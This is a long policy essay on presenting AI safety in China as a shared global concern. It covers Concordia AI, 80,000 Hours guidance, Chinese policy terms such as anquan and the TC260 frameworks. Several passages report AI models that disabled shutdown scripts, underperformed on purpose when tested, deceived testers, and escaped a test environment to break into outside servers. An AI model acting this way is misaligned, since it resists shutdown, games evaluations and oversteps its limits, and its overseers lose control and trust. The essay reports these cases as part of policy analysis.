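# Presenting AI safety in China as a shared global concern rather than a Western import

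## Where the advice comes from

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Discussion of the most capable, or "frontier", systems focuses mostly on two dangers. One is misuse, such as using a system to attack computer networks or design a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. A common rule of thumb for discussing these dangers with Chinese researchers, companies and officials is to use Chinese policy language, appeal to interests that China shares with other countries, and leave out talk of a "China threat".

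A message that follows the rule uses shared-concern framing. China-threat framing presents AI risk mainly as the danger that China gains or misuses advanced AI. Nathan Labenz, the American host of the podcast that produced *Chinese AI* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2025), described hearing the thinking behind this second framing at a conference in Berkeley. People there, some of them technical staff at leading AI developers, assumed that China would never slow down, or even that it does not care about AI safety. A Chinese researcher who hears a safety appeal based on these assumptions will mainly conclude that she is being treated as the problem.

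Brian Tse spoke to ministers at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in May 2024, and Concordia AI later published his remarks. He asked for "red lines" that the whole international community would treat as intolerable risks, a network of testing centres to give early warning, and agreed protocols for when a system approaches a red line. He named China as one of the places where such testing was already under way. He also asked for special support for poorer countries. He ended on the hope of using AI for sustainable development, and did not mention the rivalry between the United States and China.

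### Concordia AI

Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, the best-known organisation working in this way. In the interview with Labenz he called it an "independent social enterprise", a business with a social mission. *Brian Tse*, a short profile from the Bush China Foundation, calls it a "Beijing-based startup", so "social enterprise" is best read as the organisation's own description.

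His career has moved back and forth between AI work in the two countries. *Brian TSE* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, mentions that he worked early on as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan. He told Labenz that he got into AI at Tsinghua University and a hardware startup, became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and around 2019 advised OpenAI on how to release its early language models. He then returned to Beijing, helped the Beijing Academy of AI write ethics principles, and founded Concordia AI at about that time.

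The organisation works in three areas, as Tse set them out for The Cognitive Revolution:

- It advises on policy in China. Staff sit on national committees that write technical standards, and they give expert advice to government bodies.
- It helps build the technical field by working with AI laboratories and companies on their safety practices. With Shanghai AI Lab, a state-funded institute, it wrote a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, including cyberattacks, biological risk, mass manipulation and loss of control.
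- It promotes international cooperation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile of one of its senior managers, lists work with the United Nations, the global AI summits and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. The same manager's work includes publishing research on AI safety in China.

Concordia AI does not appear to have stated the rule of thumb as its own doctrine. The rule is inferred from what the organisation publishes and does, but those habits may reflect political constraints as much as any theory of persuasion. A group that works in Beijing, advises the government and sits on national committees has little room to talk about a China threat, even if it wanted to. Much of the evidence is also in English and aimed at foreigners, which makes it weaker evidence of how the staff talk to Chinese officials in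 Chinese.

### The guide of 2018 and the case against outreach

The theory is easier to find in what Tse wrote and said before Concordia AI became known. In February 2018 he and Benjamin Todd published *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, a careers guide for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their work. 80,000 Hours helped to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Todd and Tse wanted more people in the movement to become China specialists, but they did not want them to recruit in China because they thought mass outreach there would probably do harm.

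Their reasons are still in the updated copy that 80,000 Hours keeps online, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*. The main one is that first impressions are hard to reverse. In its early days in Britain and the United States, 80,000 Hours had promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate the money. Years later, many people still thought this was its central message, despite its repeated denials. Todd and Tse called this problem "lock-in". They saw a further danger in China, because the one-party state is often wary of non-governmental groups that seek change from below. If the authorities blacklist an organisation, it may never recover.

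They also thought the message was easy to get wrong. Their best example is the name of the effective altruism movement, which was first translated into Chinese as 有效利他主义. The translation used a word for altruism that implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and it sounded obviously foreign and like a political ideology. (The last two characters, *zhuyi*, correspond to "-ism" and also end the Chinese words for socialism and communism.) "Existential risk", a risk to the survival or long-term future of humanity, was also hard to translate. One candidate translation, 生存危机, closely resembled the title of a computer game, 生化危机.

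Todd and Tse pointed out that Chinese writers use historical references and quotations far more than Western writers do. A writer might quote Mozi instead of Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whom effective altruists like to cite. Mozi wrote around 400 BCE about "universal concern" (兼愛) for all people and was arguably the first consequentialist, a philosopher who judges acts by their results. The content would also have to change, because many English materials were about giving to charities in Africa, which made little sense in a country where international philanthropy is much rarer. Todd and Tse wanted people with a deep understanding of China to write new materials from scratch, and in the meantime they preferred a small number of strong connections with Chinese experts.

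This advice is sensible, but it rests on thin evidence. Todd and Tse drew on mistakes made in other countries and on a few attempts at translation. They reported no test of different wordings on Chinese readers, and they listed which messages to use in China among the things the movement still had to learn. They were also writing about a moral movement. A party-state has more reason to distrust a foreign "-ism" that seeks followers than to distrust a warning that software may fail, so the lesson may apply only partly to AI safety. In arguing against outreach, they also did not advise anyone to keep quiet about a China threat.

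### Tse's talk of 2019

That part of the rule appears the following year, in a talk Tse gave to effective altruists about cooperation between China and the West on AI. He complained that when people talk about China and AI, they always bring up the country's ambition to lead the world by 2030 and hardly notice its calls for international collaboration on security, ethics and governance. He asked his listeners to adopt new terms that "capture the two countries' urgent need to cooperate" as well as their drive to compete. He suggested two terms from American scholars, Joseph Nye's "cooperative rivalry" and Graham Allison's "coopertition".

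Tse then divided the risks of AI into accidents, misuse and the race to develop the technology, and for each he looked for something both sides already had reason to want. On misuse, he pointed to FIRST, an international body that shares information about computer security incidents. An early computer worm prompted its creation, and by his count it had ten American and eight Chinese members by 2019, including companies and public institutions. On racing, he cited a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. He said the engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared its sensitivity would make them look bad next to their competitors. The example is well chosen because it attributes the danger to competition and blames neither country.

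Tse's use of the "Thucydides Trap" shows the method most clearly. Allison coined the phrase for the tendency of an established power and a rising power to end up in conflict. Xi Jinping, China's president, used it in 2013, when he told Western visitors that the two sides should cooperate to escape the trap. Tse adapted this expression, which a Chinese leader had already approved, to describe the risk from AI. He proposed the term "Bostrom Trap" for a race to build AI that ends in disaster for everyone, after Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on the risks of advanced AI. At the end of the talk, he similarly paired President Kennedy's "world safe for diversity" with a Chinese doctrine, "harmony in diversity". On this view, countries should accept their differences and work together on common problems.

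Tse acknowledged that he had left out industrial espionage, the fusion of civilian and military technology, and civil liberties, and said that each deserved a proper discussion. These are roughly the topics that China-threat framing emphasizes. Omitting them from a short talk is reasonable, but it is harder to say whether the wider conversation can keep omitting them for years.

### From effective altruism to AI safety

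By 2023, people in the English-speaking AI safety community were arguing online about how far to take this approach. Much of the field had developed around effective altruism and the "rationalists", a loose internet circle interested in clear reasoning and the far future. Some argued that Chinese engineers could take AI risk seriously without adopting these movements' ideas, and that importing the whole subculture would put them off. One Chinese participant said that colleagues found the subject interesting and would think about moving into it if the pay were good, but that talk of changing the world struck people as naive.

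Another suggestion was to take existing *tifa* (提法) about development or national security and stretch them to cover advanced AI. A tifa is a set phrase that the Chinese Communist Party fixes for a policy matter and that officials then repeat, such as "a community with a shared future for mankind". The person who proposed the idea admitted to knowing little about Chinese language or culture. The Chinese participant flatly rejected it, saying that party slogans are a kind of role play and Westerners should not join in. The rule of thumb blurs the difference between reciting slogans back to the people who wrote them and using terms that a Chinese policy reader will recognise, which a foreigner can do without repeating the slogans.

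The same participant doubted that official Chinese statements on AI risk mean much. In this participant's view, Beijing regulates AI to protect stability at home, which no more shows interest in a treaty than regulating nuclear power stations shows interest in disarmament. Others replied that the motive might not matter, because limits imposed for the sake of stability still limit AI. These are the opinions of people writing under pseudonyms, and they don't settle the question.

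80,000 Hours now covers the subject in a separate career review, *China-related AI safety and governance*. It asks for strong Mandarin and English, skill at building networks, and the ability to understand how people in the other country think, even when one's own colleagues have no sympathy for them. It particularly stresses prudence, because one person who acts alone and gets it wrong can damage the whole field. It therefore advises newcomers to consult others and avoid unilateral action, even when they feel sure they are right. Its closest advice on framing is that people with a China-related background at Western AI companies could advise their employers on how an announcement might look to people in China. 80,000 Hours never tells anyone to avoid awkward subjects, and the review itself discusses ideological differences between the two governments and the chance that cooperation helps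 someone abuse the technology.

### The argument in four premises

Together, these sources suggest a four-premise argument that none of them states in full. A reader could accept the first three premises, and so speak to Chinese audiences in familiar terms about common interests, but still think it wrong to keep quiet about China as a rival.

1. A message that sounds foreign or hostile is discounted or blocked. This is the lesson of the 2018 guide. It covers two different failures, since readers may shrug off a message that sounds foreign, while the authorities may stop one that sounds hostile or political.

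2. Chinese policy already has words for these risks that mean nearly the same thing. Chinese officials talk about AI risk in documents such as the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and they use the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". If the meanings are close, translation costs little. If they are not, a speaker may win agreement to something she did not mean. Labenz told Tse that, with the names removed, he could not have guessed which part of the world the framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab came from. That is weaker support than it sounds, because its authors had drawn on international practice when they wrote it.

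3. The concern has real support inside China. Without this, shared-concern framing is only politeness. Concordia AI's staff have pressed the point often. The summary of a podcast with Ng and Tse, Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), has the Chinese government and AI community "well-aware" of the risks and working on them, and it concludes that international coordination is "quite possible".

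4. Naming China as the adversary loses more cooperation than it gains in candour. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that American export controls on advanced chips had caused resentment in China and were perhaps one of the biggest obstacles to a sense of common ground. That is evidence about a policy, though, and only indirectly about words. A better argument comes from the researcher Jeffrey Ding, whose observation 80,000 Hours passes on: Western coverage of AI quickly appears in Chinese translation, while little travels the other way. A speaker who talks of common interests in Beijing and of the China threat in Washington should therefore expect the Beijing audience to read both. On the other side of the scale are the subjects Tse set aside in 2019. Espionage and military use do not go away when nobody mentions them, and a Western official who cares about them may stop trusting a speaker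 who never does.

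## Putting AI safety into Chinese policy language

The Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, is the obvious place to look for any existing Chinese policy language on the dangers of advanced AI. It is not binding, but Chinese officials began to promote it at once. Within a week, China's ambassador to the UN had sent it to the secretary-general (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). In early November, Gao Lin, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and oversees AI, told technical standards writers to use it as a guiding framework, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

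### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) contains several clauses that a safety advocate can quote almost unchanged. It calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. It also proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". China wants countries to act together against misuse by terrorists and transnational criminal groups, and supports discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI.

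Other clauses serve China's case against American export controls on advanced chips. They state that every country, whatever its size, power or system of government, should have the same right to build and use AI. China therefore opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The clauses don't name the United States, but any Chinese official would understand that they refer to it.

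The clause on equal rights is awkward because it belongs to both lists. It can support Tse's request at Seoul for special support for poorer countries, but also a complaint about export controls on chips. A Western speaker can quote the line on human control without taking a position on export controls, but endorsing the whole Initiative means taking China's side on them.

China has since built on the Initiative. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement a year later. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert observations from the Asia Society, reports that the signatories include Russia,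 Brazil and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. The organisation concentrates on infrastructure and training for developing countries, so an advocate who wanted it to test frontier models would be asking it to change its priorities.

### One word for safety and security

*Anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. The word appears in the Chinese names of both the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) and the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, China's main AI safety guidance. In a speech in July 2026, Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version uses "security", while the newsletter Sinocism's bilingual edition, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety", which is also correct.

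For English-speaking researchers, "AI safety" usually suggests a system that fails or slips out of control, while "security" suggests an attacker. *Anquan* covers both, as well as political security. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, included a threat to the security of China's political regime in his list of six main risks from AI (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The term also extends to trade policy. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) lists foreign export controls as an AI *anquan* risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. A couple of pages earlier, it lists models that deceive the people testing them.

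In English, Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security", although its newsletter is called AI Safety in China. The slash shows that the Chinese term is ambiguous, but readers still have to work out which meaning a Chinese author had in mind.

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued that Western researchers were misreading Chinese commitments to AI safety. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the pledge as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries about guarding against catastrophic risks. Colville pointed instead to standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. They require developers to guard against 31 main "safety and security risks",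 and violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly.

A body central to drafting the standard helped write a set of sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and bad foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Ten of the seventeen companies contributed to the standards. The pledge included a promise to "red-team" models, which means attacking them with difficult questions to find their faults, and Colville argues that these companies already knew which topics the regulator wanted the questions to cover. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and described the government's efforts to preserve minority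 cultures. Alibaba's named some, but also recommended government-sponsored ones.

Colville is right about which meaning of "AI safety" has legal force. A company must file its model with the regulator and meet these standards before it can legally launch in China, whereas the pledge was voluntary. But a company that screens its chatbot for remarks about Taiwan can also test whether the model resists being shut down, and the chatbot's answers don't show whether the company runs such tests. The objection is most useful as a warning that a Chinese company's agreement to "AI safety" tells a foreign partner very little unless the text specifies the danger.

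### How official usage has widened

Chinese texts now mention the danger of losing control of AI much more often. TC260 first described such a scenario in version 1.0 of its framework, in September 2024. The committee could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In version 2.0, a year later, it added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" part of a new principle. It also introduced rules for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

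*Anquan* also kept its older meaning. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0 of the framework, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote in a commentary on the regulator's website that the framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, a list that covers the full range of meanings of *anquan*.

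TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The committee cites reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately underperformed when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of a test environment into outside systems. In the preface, it warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, or AI making itself better at an accelerating pace, and calls for attention and vigilance over whether this will outrun human foresight and control. It also wants research on common norms for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). English-speaking safety researchers would recognise all of these concerns. The committee wrote the document under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, so it is reasonable to treat the warning in the preface as the regulator's own.

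None of these frameworks is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the regulator has been slow to issue new binding rules and instead exerts influence through the yearly framework updates. The frameworks have more political than legal standing, since the release notice from the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the first two versions as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

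At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi himself asked for laws, monitoring and early warning to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, the official English version of the speech). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert responses, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control (失控) specific to AI, but she was less sure what he meant by it. In Chinese policy, "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She saw no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended.

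Right after the sentence on human control, Xi told his audience to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, an Associated Press report, Ng and Chan (2026) interpreted this as a complaint about American curbs on technology. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that warns about superintelligent AI, lists the lines on loss of control among the signs that China wants to coordinate. Those lines may well be such a sign, but Xi delivered them together with his objection to overstretching national security.

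In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存). This plain phrase conveys the idea of "existential risk", for which Todd and Tse could not find a good Chinese noun in 2018.

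The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cites Matt Sheehan's judgement that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. He also cautions that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst", that the essay may express only the journal's view, and that it contains no call to slow down. Qing Yuan also blames rounds of unilateral export controls by "certain countries" for making it hard to cooperate on joint risk assessment and military AI, and advises starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A shorter version on the journal's website, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), keeps the sentence on human survival but omits the export controls, probably only because it reprints just the first part of the essay.

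### A worked translation

The following example is illustrative. No organisation has made this proposal, but the Chinese terms are real. Suppose that a Western group wants to say:

*Companies should test frontier models for loss of control before release. They should show that people can always shut a model down, halt deployment if it crosses a red line, and share warnings through a network of AI safety institutes.*

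| English phrase | Term from Chinese documents | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "frontier models" | 前沿模型, "frontier models" (Qing Yuan) | Nearly everything | A threshold for which models count |
| "test before release" | "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | Testing, with more attention to riskier systems | The deadline. Risk levels also depend on where and how widely people use a system, as well as on its abilities |
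| "loss of control" | 失控, "loss of control" (TC260) | The central idea, including models that evade shutdown | The scale. The same word covers one robot going wrong in a warehouse |
| "people can always shut a model down" | 可中断性, "interruptibility" (TC260) | The technical meaning | The duty to prove it. TC260 uses the word when it describes the problem |
| "halt deployment if it crosses a red line" | 划定不可逾越的安全红线, "draw safety red lines that cannot be crossed" (Qing Yuan) | An absolute limit | The halt, and a line common to all countries |
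| "share warnings through a network of AI safety institutes" | "early warning and emergency response systems" (Xi), "within the United Nations framework" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | Early warning and an international setting | The promise to tell other countries, and the small expert group |

Put together, the Chinese terms give something like this:

*To ensure that AI always remains under human control, countries should establish a testing and assessment system for frontier models based on risk levels, prevent loss of control, improve interruptibility and draw safety red lines that cannot be crossed. They should strengthen early warning and emergency response within the United Nations framework.*

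This version translates the nouns well but leaves out the obligations. Nobody has to test by a certain date, stop anything or tell anyone, so a Chinese official could probably agree to it without asking for permission. The remedy is to keep the Chinese nouns and restore the obligations in ordinary Chinese, which has words for "before release" and "stop".

The last row involves a choice as well as a loss of detail. A network that the United States and its partners set up without China can look like one of the "exclusive groups" that China opposes. Moving the work to the UN avoids that impression but is slow, and Qing Yuan complains that negotiating a single global standard often takes years.

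Chinese writers can explain the danger in everyday rather than official language. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) compared the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary then cites Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole Earth into paperclips and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, before turning to Xi's speech.

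Even a Party website can quote foreign thinkers, which counts slightly against Todd and Tse's preference for Chinese authorities such as Mozi, though it may matter who is quoting them. Zhong Yan presented the danger as shared but also blamed the United States, calling the incident proof that it pays too little attention to safety.

### Which risks translate

Close observers of the 2026 conference disagreed about how much agreement the common vocabulary reflects. Alvin Graylin, who attended, thought proposals about loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction". Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he found that leading Chinese laboratories mostly treat it as a matter of compliance. He thought joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects, though biological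 and chemical misuse also received little attention. He came close to endorsing the rule of thumb when he wrote, "Cooperation is possible, but it depends on framing."

In the same publication, Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking". He agreed that *anquan* had more often meant public safety and social stability, but thought this was beginning to change. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke argued that Xi's distinction between risks internal and external to AI systems overlaps with Western worries about control and misuse, even if the language differs.

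The overlap is looser than Loke suggests. TC260's framework sorts risks into three groups: "inherent" flaws in the technology, risks in its application, and "secondary" effects on society. Misuse is an application risk. Inherent risks include models deceiving their testers and even American export controls, but AI escaping human control is a secondary risk. A speaker who tells a Chinese audience that "inherent risk" means misalignment will confuse people who have read the framework.

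Otherwise the three accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different subjects. Graylin was writing about regulators and commercial laboratories, Triolo mainly about research institutes and standards bodies, and Loke about the text of a speech. Loss of control can appear in the president's speech and on the agenda in Shanghai's research institutes while a company's engineers spend their time on the 2,000 questions. Graylin's evidence matters most for a proposal that companies would have to carry out, but it dates from July, two months before Framework 3.0 and four months before the *Qiushi* essay.

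Misuse is easier to raise than other risks because the 2023 Initiative already has a clause on terrorists and criminals, and neither government has to see itself as the culprit. This works better for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking. The hacking ability of the best models has changed how Beijing sees the dangers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*. But The Straits Times reported that the models Chen Yixin singled out as a threat to Chinese infrastructure were American, from Anthropic and OpenAI. A proposal on "cyber misuse" will be easy to translate, but each side may picture the other as the misuser.

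Loss of control is a lower priority. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, acknowledges that highly general AI could escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's AI Safety in China. CAICT's reason was that loss of control is unlikely in the near term. It seems to have made that judgement around the start of 2026, some months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance for industry, safety appears mainly as a condition of growth: a "safety core" has to go inside the "development flywheel". Advocates could borrow this argument too, but it supports safety measures in general rather than work on loss of control in particular.

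## Is the concern already Chinese? Concordia AI's reports and their critics

Chinese researchers released 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to the latest edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* (Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse, July 2026). EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored roughly one paper in ten.

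The reports are the most systematic evidence for the third premise, that the concern has real support inside China. Earlier editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 edition, Jason Zhou, Ng and Tse counted nearly 15 Chinese AI safety papers a month over the previous six months, up from an average of six over the seven months before that. Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, traced the monthly count in the same database from a couple of papers in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

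Growth of more than tenfold in three years is too large to be explained by how the papers were counted. It is less clear how much of the growth is specific to safety, because Chinese AI research of every kind has grown too. A university group also gives up much less by writing a paper than a company does by delaying a product.

### How Concordia AI counts

Zhou, Ng and Tse counted a paper if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and if it studied frontier models, meaning mostly large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research. They acknowledged that leaving out work on smaller models excluded many papers relevant to safety. They called a research group "key" if at least one member had been among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three qualifying papers. This threshold was higher than in 2023, so the number of key groups fell from 13 to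 11 while output rose. If Concordia AI has kept the threshold at three papers, the later jump to 28 groups partly reflects the jump in papers, since more groups will meet a fixed threshold when everyone publishes more.

The reports cover much less than *anquan* does. Zhou, Ng and Tse took their definition of frontier AI from Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and adapted their research categories from Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. They excluded lethal autonomous weapons to focus on non-military risks. They also excluded most security topics, such as protecting a model's data or preventing theft of the model, but kept the use of AI for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons.

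These choices are sensible for a foreign reader who wants to know whether anyone in China does what she would call AI safety. They also make AI safety look more like a shared concern, because a search for Chinese papers that fit a Western definition will mostly find work that looks familiar to Westerners. Leaving out military AI also removes the area where the two governments are most obviously rivals.

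Concordia AI wrote the reports with foreign readers in mind. Tse gave the first edition to other guests at Bletchley, and his staff briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that a delegation went to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees on international cooperation. The reports therefore answer the people Labenz met in Berkeley, who assumed that China does not care about AI safety.

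The wording is also hopeful. In the 2024 edition, Concordia AI wrote that China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration indicates "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers". It called Chinese discussion of biological risks "nascent", which implies that more will follow. Only two of the eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and the West since 2022 had focused on frontier safety, and Concordia AI described these as "a growing but still minor fraction". None of this is false, but a less hopeful writer could have used the same facts to describe a government with other priorities.

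### Weak spots in the 2024 edition, and since

Zhou, Ng and Tse published most of the evidence for that less hopeful account. Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had described how they trained models to follow human intentions or avoid harmful content, but none reported testing for frontier risks. Ant Group, a financial technology company, claimed that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics, but nobody outside the company could verify this. China's top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues".

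A national standard of February 2024 mentioned deception and self-replication as long-term risks but required no action on them. On content, by contrast, it required companies to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, 96% of which had to pass. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security, a year later, still dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks. By 2026 this had begun to change, and a state-backed safety benchmark had added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse.

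Little is known about Chinese public opinion on AI risk. Zhou, Ng and Tse found no poll with a fully representative sample. In the only new poll they had, from the state-backed outlet The Paper, 63% of respondents thought AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. But more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and it was unclear what the pollsters meant by "loss of control".

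There is better evidence that ordinary people worry about particular products. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security issued guidance on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, under the title "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The phrase soon passed a million views on Xiaohongshu, a social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The ministry warned that the agent could spread misinformation, and the national cybersecurity response team warned of leaked data and malicious plug-ins. Loss of control is a different worry, though people who read such warnings may be easier to interest in it later.

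The companies remain the weakest part of the case. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match only 31 of them (3.6%) to a published safety result, and only nine had a result available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have run other tests privately. Counting every release since 2021 also probably makes the record look worse than counting only flagship models would, since five out of ten companies publish safety evaluations, according to the notes to Labenz's episode.

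The Chinese companies' unfulfilled safety commitments are harder to explain away. At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI companies from several countries committed to publishing frameworks for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy". The frameworks were still missing when Labenz visited in summer 2026. His best guess was that Chinese companies and the government both regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own framework would be overstepping. If he is right, a foreigner who wants Chinese companies to adopt such frameworks should ask the regulator first.

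### Testing the models

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares what models can do with how safely they behave. Its first report covered models from 15 developers around the world in the third quarter of 2025. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that only 40% of models scored above 80 on one measure of safeguards, and a fifth scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families, from Anthropic and OpenAI, stayed above 80 throughout. On a test of honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning of loss of control, only four models passed 80.

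Concordia AI's findings got worse in 2026. In May its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while "loss-of-control safety stagnates". In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier, so a change in measurement may account for some of the increase.

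These figures cover American as well as Chinese models, which suits a message about common danger. The ranking is less convenient for a Beijing organisation. By July 2026 the platform covered 47 models, and those from OpenAI and Anthropic ranked highest. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research group, had found a similar order when he studied how easily people can break models' safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and Chinese models were easier still. Labenz thought that without the two leaders, much of the gap between American and Chinese models would disappear.

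Concordia AI publishes all this in Chinese as well as English. This is better evidence of domestic support than another count of papers, because a group in Beijing can tell Chinese readers that Chinese models are less safe and still keep its seats on government committees.

### The China Media Project's criticism

In late 2025 the *Nature* article "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage" urged other governments to "get on board" with China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. About a week later Colville replied for the China Media Project. He wanted readers to measure China's regulations, promises and discussions, "amplified by well-connected groups" like Concordia AI, against observable safety failures. His organisation's tests had found that leading Chinese chatbots gave out dangerous information more readily than OpenAI's.

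Colville also argued that the Chinese government wants AI mainly for national standing. He cited the State Council's 2017 plan, which by his account put international status first among AI's benefits, ahead of security and economic growth. He quoted an official commentary's claim that TC260's second safety framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. He wrote that some Chinese scientists might sincerely want cooperation for safety's sake, but that nobody should assume the government shares their priorities or that those scientists can push against it.

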